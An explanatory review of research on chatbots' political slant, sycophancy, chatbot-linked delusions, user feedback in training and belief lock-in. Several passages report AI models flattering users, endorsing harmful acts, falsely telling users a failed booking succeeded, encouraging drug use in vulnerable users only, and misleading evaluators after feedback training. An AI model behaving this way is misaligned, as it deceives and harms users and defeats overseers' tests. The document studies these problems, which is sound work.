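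Covertness therefore can't explain why Kalla's chatbot had so little effect. Sabour's participants had to consult the adviser, and the advice was about the exact decision they faced. They also had little reason to prefer one option beforehand, and because the scenario was made up, they risked neither money nor a friendship. People spending their own money might look at reviews or ask someone else. But many real requests to chatbots are more like this experiment than like a political argument, and a developer paid to promote certain products would have an obvious motive to exploit such requests.

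### Chatbots as a source of political knowledge

So far, opinion change has appeared mostly as a possible harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed. Its survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, reported in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. The 13% figure is higher than the 8% of US adults in Pew's survey two years later, but such figures depend heavily on the question asked. CITP Blog cites US estimates of election-related use ranging from 8% to 40%.

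AISI then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine. On the subjects they had researched, they came to agree more with the true claims and less with the false ones. The improvement was nearly identical for chatbots and search engines, and it held even when AISI had prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

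This result eases one common fear, that fluent but mistaken answers would mislead voters. The trials covered only short sessions with a handful of models in one country, as AISI acknowledges, and people at home may check answers less carefully than people in a study. The result also doesn't rule out a political slant. GPT-4o's summaries in the Yale study were accurate and still moved opinions, so a chatbot could teach people true things about immigration while shifting their views on immigration policy, and a test of their knowledge would not detect the shift.

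### Why the results differ

The political scientist John Zaller's older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it accounts for much of the disagreement. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on this distinction, which roughly matches the one between exposure and the effect per exposure. Most laboratory experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. Kalla's field experiment let people encounter or miss the message in their ordinary lives, and the effect almost disappeared.

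On this account, a chatbot's influence should be greatest where people often ask about a subject, have no settled view on it and plan to act on the answer. Health questions, purchases and little-known local candidates fit that description better than national tax policy. A null result on a famous controversy would then be weak evidence about chatbots' influence on other subjects.

It is harder to judge whether small effects build up with repeated exposure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, which supports Karell's suggestion that small effects could compound. But those experiments exposed participants to the bias repeatedly by design. Kalla found no sign of a large accumulated effect on a political view over eight weeks of everyday use. Both findings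 could be right if frequent exposure does compound but people seldom get it on any one political question. People might still encounter a latent slant often in total, through small biases on hundreds of different subjects, but no experiment here tested that.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader better than the best humans, we should see the results outside the laboratory, and we don't. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects chatbots to persuade whole electorates. It is a weaker objection to concerns about latent slant, because an unintended shift of about a point would involve no campaign to discover and would be hard to separate from other influences on public opinion.

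A second field experiment could distinguish between these explanations if it recorded how often each participant received a relevant answer and how slanted that answer was. It would need to cover obscure subjects as well as contested ones, and include a group that used no chatbot. If the effect rose steadily with the number of slanted answers, the small average effect Kalla found would mostly reflect rare exposure. If the opinions of people who had received dozens of slanted answers shifted no more than those of people who had received none, the reassuring interpretation would have much stronger support.

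## Do chatbots harden what users already believe, or moderate it?

Sycophancy could leave a population more certain and more divided because it pushes each user further towards what they already think, whereas a latent slant pushes all of a chatbot's users the same way.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he read his girlfriend's messages because she had seemed distant, and asks whether that was wrong. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that his need for honesty is valid and that he was only protecting himself. A franker one might reply that his worry is understandable, but that he should have asked her and owes her an apology. A fact-checker would find nothing false in either answer. Post-training can favour the first kind of answer because raters tend to like it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

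Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false facts, such as confirming that Sydney is the capital of Australia, from agreement with bad reasoning, such as telling a student that one failed exam could ruin her future. A chatbot can also flatter a user by contradicting her. For example, if she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, it can tell her what she hoped to hear by answering that she did what was right for her. A model that never agrees with false facts may still flatter users in this way constantly.

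### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned. On general requests for advice, the humans did so 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The chart shows the gap as a difference from the human rate, so the 48% appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

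The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

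These rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user did. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests for advice, though the pattern held when the researchers counted the other answers in different ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so current models may be more or less sycophantic.

### What endorsement does to the user

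Cheng and colleagues had 1,605 participants imagine themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Participants who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and by 1 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1 to 1.5 points for the imagined disputes and by half a point for the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

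However, in a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of endorsement and criticism, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides, which better isolates the effect of agreement.

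Participants preferred the endorsing chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This may partly reflect a preference for praise over criticism, but participants also seem to have mistaken agreement for fairness. They called the endorsing chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one, and those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had little to alert them that it was missing.

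In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers attributed the same replies either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the replies less when they were attributed to an AI, but the endorsement in them affected participants' judgement just as much.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Vanity alone could explain these results, but a chatbot's agreement can also mislead a user who cares only about the truth and reasons flawlessly, if she treats that agreement as independent evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a mathematical model of a user who wants to know, for example, whether vaccines are safe.

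In the model they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. News items about vaccines point towards the truth three times in five and away from it twice in five. The user says she has doubts, and the chatbot replies with an alarming item. By Bayes' rule, she should weight each possibility by how likely the item would be if that possibility were true. An alarming item has a probability of 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe, so

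P(dangerous | alarming item) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. A second alarming item would take it to 69%, and twelve in a row to over 99%.

This calculation is correct if the chatbot picked the item at random. Suppose instead that it looked at two items and showed her whichever matched the opinion she had just expressed. It would have at least one alarming item to show 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous (1 − 0.4²) and 64% of the time if they are safe (1 − 0.6²). She should then put the probability that vaccines are dangerous at 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64), or about 57%. If the chatbot would also invent an alarming item when it had none, she would see one whether or not vaccines are dangerous, and should stay at 50%.

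With the same numbers, a strictly truthful chatbot can still mislead her. Because vaccines are safe, a chatbot that picked true items at random would give her an alarming one only 40% of the time, and over a long conversation the reassuring items would outweigh the alarming ones. A chatbot that picks true items to please her gives her an alarming one 64% of the time whenever she voices doubt. As her doubts grow, she voices them more often, which gives the chatbot more occasions to confirm them.

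Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered users and could invent evidence, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim at some point. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence lowered this risk but did not remove it. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic lowered it much further, though they found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot was truthful than when it made things up.

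The remaining risk for warned users is small. If a user's assumptions about how chatbots behave are right on average, it follows from probability theory that such errors occur in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over more and less sycophantic chatbots. The simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot. Real people can ask a doctor or a friend, but they apply Bayes' rule less exactly, so we can't use these simulations to estimate how often real people spiral.

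In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the same idea on people. They gave 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule, that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another example from a chatbot. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would show them that the guess was wrong.

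When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, only 5.9% did, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 8.4% for a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used the standard chatbot still became more confident, by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while confidence in the random group fell by 57 points. The choice of examples seems to have misled participants, and flattery was evidently not necessary. With a chatbot told to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the standard one.

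Political or moral beliefs may be harder to strengthen this way than beliefs about a number puzzle, in which people have no stake. But Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### Delusions in long conversations

In the most serious reports, people developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He reportedly had no history of mental illness, and he carried on even after he began to suspect the chatbot was flattering him. By late 2025, the Human Line Project had collected almost 300 such accounts,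 and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

Such cases show that chatbots can endorse delusions, but not that they cause them. Ketamine can distort a person's sense of reality, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a published case report, also involves drugs. A chatbot might trigger a psychotic episode or worsen one that had already begun. But someone who is becoming ill might also talk to a chatbot more, and work it into delusions that would have developed anyway.

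Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed 35 cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. The timing alone does not show whether chatbot use caused the symptoms. According to another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and most reports include no structured psychiatric assessment. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that sycophancy and invented facts do harm in combination with a user's existing vulnerabilities, but they present this mechanism as provisional.

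OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer calculated that the first figure came to 560,000 people, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimates are based on OpenAI's automated analysis of conversations and have not been peer reviewed. More importantly, they include users who seem unwell for any reason, and some of any 800 million people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week even without chatbots.

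To estimate how much chatbots contribute, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use them, or detailed records of what came first. They have only begun to look for this evidence. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) note in a study of hospital records, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, that earlier work consisted mainly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, along with one analysis from Denmark. ChatGPT has also changed since OpenAI's estimate. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates meant to detect risks that emerge gradually, as these spirals reportedly do.

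### Do chatbots tell partisans what they want to hear?

A chatbot with memory could be sycophantic about politics even if the user states no opinion, because it can draw on what she said weeks earlier. In an audit just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton CITP tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account received the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Each setting was repeated because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single answer with memory could differ from a single answer without it by chance. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being given the memory setting.

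With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 SD, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. In 19% of comparisons, the answer given with memory on leaned towards the user's party by one point or more relative to the answer given with memory off. In 14%, it leaned away from that party by one point or more. The shift was clearest for Democrats, while the shift for Republicans could be due to chance.

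Princeton CITP repeated the audit a week after the election, with 167 users. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 SD this time, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time (p = .07). ChatGPT also recommended candidates more often. Before the vote, it did so in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. The recommendations were equally common with memory on and off, and most favoured Democrats, so the increase did not come from flattering partisans. It may have happened because the election was over or just because the question was in the past tense.

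Both sets of results are preliminary, and one of the AI judges came from OpenAI, whose product was being tested. If the results hold up, personalised slant is real but small compared with the slant in the answers all users get. On a set of news questions used in both audits, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side. A tenth of a point of personalisation is far too small to reverse that, so a Republican who asked those questions would usually have encountered some disagreement.

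The audits also measured chatbots' answers, not users' beliefs. The 0.10 SD describes variation in the answers, so it is not comparable with the opinion shifts in persuasion experiments. Since people absorb only part of any slant they read, the effect on their opinions is probably much smaller. Some of the shift may not be flattery, because a chatbot that remembers a user's interest in childcare costs may reasonably say more about those costs.

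### Chatbots that reduce polarisation

Chatbots can also bring partisans closer together when researchers design them to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position. The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other.

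The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed most when a chatbot posed as an opponent and agreed with them. Compared with a chatbot that posed as a fellow partisan and agreed, it narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. A chatbot that posed as a fellow partisan and disagreed narrowed the gap by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which is a less attractive way to reduce division. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later.

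Agreement alone did not harden people's views in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Participants' positions ended up much the same whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed, which seems to conflict with the findings of Rathje and colleagues. The measure may explain some of the difference, because participants rated how strongly they agreed with a summary of their own opinion, and most presumably agreed strongly from the start, leaving little room for an increase.

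In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either argue with a chatbot or write an essay alone. In each case, some defended their own view and others had to argue against it. People who defended their own view while the chatbot argued the opposing side became less hostile to the other side, by 0.27 standard deviations after a cooperative discussion and 0.34 after a debate. Their opinions also moved further towards the other side than those of people who defended their own view in an essay.

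Participants assigned to argue against their own view gained less at first, perhaps because the chatbot was defending what they already believed. A cooperative tone helped them but made no clear difference to people defending their own view. Overall, the chatbot conversations did no better than the essays, but only 58 people wrote essays, too few to detect a modest advantage. On one measure, support for democratic norms, people who defended their own view against a chatbot scored lower afterward than those who defended it in an essay.

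In these experiments, the chatbots that reduced polarisation most gave people something they would not have come up with themselves, either a good case for the other side or an opponent who shared their view. Standard chatbots are not instructed to do either. Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations, so users may not want chatbots to do this. Developers who train their models on users' ratings could therefore steer the models away from the conversations that reduced polarisation.

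## How do users' reactions get back into the models?

A user's praise for a flattering answer can affect the answers other people receive later. Reactions reach new models by four routes: users' ratings of answers, training on chat logs, training on text that users have published, and demand, which influences the models developers keep. Each can complete a feedback loop in which models influence users, whose reactions and writing then shape later models.

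### Ratings and chat logs

A developer can learn from a thumbs-up that a user liked an answer, but not whether she liked its accuracy, its tone or the fact that it agreed with her. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. A chat log contains much more information than a rating, including the user's opinions and corrections and the chatbot's replies.

Ratings and logs can affect a model within months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. But developers publish little about which chats they select or how much weight they give those chats, so we know more about what their policies allow them to do with users' data than about what they do with it.

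According to the current version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The version published in March 2026 did not mention this exception. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on business customers' data.

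Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve Claude if the user allows it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Incognito chats are exempt, but Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. When a user rates an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after separating it from the user's identity. The rule on consumer chats took effect in October 2025, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic also stores chats for five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days if not, and *Updates to our consumer terms* excludes deleted conversations from future training. One conversation could therefore contribute to several generations of models.

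### Text that users publish

People also post essays, reviews and comments that a chatbot wrote or influenced. If a developer later gathers this text for the first stage of training, the new model learns from it as it does from any other writing. Opting out of training on chats doesn't cover what people post on the open web.

This route is slow, since the developer has to collect the pages and train a new model. It is also poorly documented, because outsiders can rarely trace a model's behavior to particular pages. A chatbot that searches the web can read a new post the same day, but this changes its answer without changing the model.

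Some users have reportedly posted transcripts and prompts to preserve a chatbot persona they had grown attached to, sometimes hoping that later models would pick it up. These reports are anecdotal evidence that people try to pass a persona on, but it is unclear whether they succeed. Such posts would make up a tiny part of any training collection. To show an effect, a researcher would need to compare models trained with and without these posts.

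### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves ratings. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its report *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

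During post-training, OpenAI scores each answer on criteria such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these reward signals determine which answers the model learns to give. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

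An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, with 0.76 against 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer does, with 0.75 against 0.70. The model learns to flatter once ratings count for more than 40%, even though the answers and the users are the same.

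OpenAI's two posts do not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and in the second it described user ratings as a likely contributor. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (his comments appear in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*).

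Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so measuring approval was a poor way to detect flattery.

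Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well to it. It later called that decision wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

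### How protests brought a model back

User demand can shape models even when no ratings or chat logs enter training. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). These users were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

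OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more ways to adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Model release notes* also credit user feedback for changes to tone and conversational flow in GPT-5.3 Instant.

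According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April. If the 0.1% refers to a user base of about 800 million, it represents 800,000 people. The figure may understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

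Users' protests affected which model was available and, within about six months, the design of its successors. Responding to protests gives extra weight to people who pay and complain, whose tastes may differ from everyone else's. OpenAI documents its decisions but not how it turned the complaints into changes in training. A demand for warmth does not have to produce sycophancy, since a chatbot can be friendly while telling someone she is wrong.

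### Why training for approval can reward changing the user

The GPT-4o update made a model better at giving people what they already liked. In principle, training can also reward a model for changing what people like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes this problem mathematically.

Training methods usually assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores a system's actions according to a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If the person scores each action a as they see it at the time, the system's total reward is

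R_θ0(a_0) + R_θ1(a_1) + R_θ2(a_2) + …

The system's early actions can influence later values of θ, so it can raise its total score by doing what the person wants or by changing the person so that its later actions score higher.

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. His total is zero after two steps. From the third step onwards, converting Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone, even though at the start he would have wanted the system never to convert him.

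Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, changing the person is the best strategy over a long enough period.

Optimizing only for the short term does not solve the problem, because a system optimized for the next click will choose clickbait, which attracts attention now but reduces trust later. A system optimized over a longer period may avoid it. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help against flattery that users come to resent. But it could encourage flattery that changes users so that they stay satisfied, as in Bob's case.

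In chatbot training, people usually rate an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence its own rating. Carroll and colleagues compare standard post-training to a system that counts only the person's final opinion. Such a system ignores Bob's initial objection, so converting him is rewarded from the first step. Similarly, a chatbot's answer could earn a better rating by flattering the rater or leaving out inconvenient information.

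The same equations could describe a harmful change in someone's preferences or a good one, such as when a tutor gets a bored pupil to enjoy algebra. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such systems and found that each either risked rewarding unwelcome influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. Their results show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not whether training would produce it.

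### Singling out the users who reward flattery

A model can gain even more approval if it treats some users differently from others. In an invented example, 98 of a chatbot's 100 users rate honest answers 0.7 and flattery 0.6, while the other two rate honest answers 0.2 and flattery 1.0.

| How the chatbot answers | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | (98 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2) / 100 | 0.690 |
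| With flattery to everyone | (98 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.0) / 100 | 0.608 |
| With flattery to the two only | (98 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.0) / 100 | 0.706 |

Training for high ratings therefore favours a model that can tell the two apart. If it couldn't, honesty would get higher ratings than flattery unless more than 11% of users were like those two. The model could use memory or the way someone writes to tell them apart. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

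Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in a simulation that training can produce this behaviour. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, converse with users played by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like those the users liked and fewer like those the users disliked.

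Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to claim that a failed flight booking had succeeded, since the user could not see the error. In therapy-style conversations, some users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

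Standard tests would probably miss such a model, because its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different after training with the 2%. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the failure.

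The researchers designed their simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows that targeting can emerge but not how often it does in commercial training. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because the model normally has no information about who will score its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. GPT-4o, a commercial model, became more sycophantic after an update in which OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward. But OpenAI noticed that flattery within days because it was so obvious, and did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. Targeted flattery would be harder to notice, so the lack of reports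 is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Later evidence suggests that preference models don't simply copy users' tastes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than of conversations in general. It then tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict on a decision that depended on the user's own values. For each prompt, the preference model picked the best of 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have obscured a modest effect.

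### What weakens the link

Developers also train models in ways that depend less on anyone's approval. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so the training doesn't reward flattery. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the feedback loop can entrench false beliefs, but they also expect people's own fact-checking and the abilities that models gain independently of people to work against this. Such training is less useful for personal questions, such as whether someone should leave her husband, because no program can check the answer, and flattery on these questions can do serious harm.

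Many developers also use synthetic data, examples written by models, often to illustrate written principles such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. This reduces the share of training that depends on users' reactions, although Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central. Synthetic data may also pass on old reactions if the model that writes the examples learned its habits from users' ratings.

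Written principles help only if the rewards in training support them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was sycophantic anyway.

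## Can the loop between users and models lock beliefs in?

If models learn from users and users learn from models, people could grow more confident in a belief just because it keeps circulating. The lock-in hypothesis, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, predicts that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change.

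The paper defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have become marginal or vanished. This can happen without AI. The paper's examples include the belief that the Sun circles the Earth and the acceptance of slavery, though in the second case there may be no objective truth to find. The hypothesis adds a specific mechanism by which chatbots could cause lock-in.

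### How an echo can outweigh evidence

Suppose the residents of a town want to know how much lead is in their shared water supply. Each resident tests her tap every week with an imprecise kit and tells a chatbot her current estimate. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates, and she uses its answer to improve her own. This works well the first time. But her next estimate already includes the chatbot's answer, which was partly based on her earlier report. If she and the chatbot each treat the other's estimates as independent evidence, they count the same readings again.

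In the mathematical model that Qiu and colleagues use, each person has two beliefs. Her private estimate is the average of her own readings. Her aggregate belief combines those readings with what she hears from others, and it is the only one she reveals. Each belief also has a weight, which measures how much evidence its holder thinks she has. If one reading has a weight of 1, her private estimate has a weight of t after t rounds. The weights of the aggregate beliefs follow the rule

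q_(t+1) = p_(t+1) + W q_t,

where p lists everyone's private weights, q lists their aggregate weights, and W is the trust matrix, a table of how much each participant trusts each other one. A trust of 0 means ignoring someone, 1 means accepting her stated confidence in full, and 0.2 means treating it as worth a fifth as much. Each new aggregate estimate is an average of the person's private estimate and the beliefs she hears, weighted in the same way.

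Now take one chatbot and N − 1 users who don't talk to each other. The chatbot trusts each user to degree λ1, and each user trusts the chatbot to degree λ2. If every user's belief has weight b, the chatbot collects (N − 1)λ1b from them, and each user then takes back λ2 times that amount, or (N − 1)λ1λ2b. The trip from users to chatbot and back takes two rounds, so the echo grows on average by a factor of

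√((N − 1)λ1λ2)

per round. This is the matrix's spectral radius, the rate at which repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually makes quantities grow or shrink. The table shows what happens with 100 users and one chatbot (N = 101) if trust is the same in both directions and everyone, including the chatbot, takes one reading per round.

| Trust | Spectral radius | Weight of a user's belief after 20 rounds | Where beliefs end up |
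|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 27 readings | At the truth |
| 0.1 | 1 | 120 readings | At the truth |
| 0.2 | 2 | About 1,050,000 readings | At a false value |

With trust of 0.2, each resident is as confident after 20 rounds as if she had seen over a million readings, though she has taken only 20 and the whole group about 2,000. Her own evidence grows by one reading per round, while the echo quadruples every two rounds, so a reading taken two rounds later than another has only about a quarter of its influence on the final belief. The first few rounds therefore settle the answer, and any errors in those readings carry into it.

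Qiu and colleagues prove that when the radius is above 1, beliefs fail to converge on the truth with probability 1. The printed theorem refers to the private estimates, but this must be a slip, because those are plain averages of independent readings and approach the truth whatever the chatbot does. The proof in the appendix concerns the error in the aggregate beliefs, for which the result makes sense.

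However, "false" in the theorem means only "not exactly right". In the example, the early rounds contain hundreds of independent readings, whose errors mostly cancel. The residents would become far too sure of a value that was typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single reading. The loop is more worrying if the early errors are all in the same direction, for instance because the first batch of kits reads too high. Accurate kits would later correct the mistake in a town without the loop, but not in one where the echo already outweighed their readings.

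The lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. If trust in both directions fell from 0.2 to 0.05 after round 20, the echo would shrink about as fast as it had grown, and each resident's own readings would outweigh it within 16 more rounds. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, but overall trust must stay high enough to keep the echo growing. People in this model are stuck because they keep trusting the chatbot, so a scandal that destroyed their trust could free them.

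### A simulation with 100 artificial users

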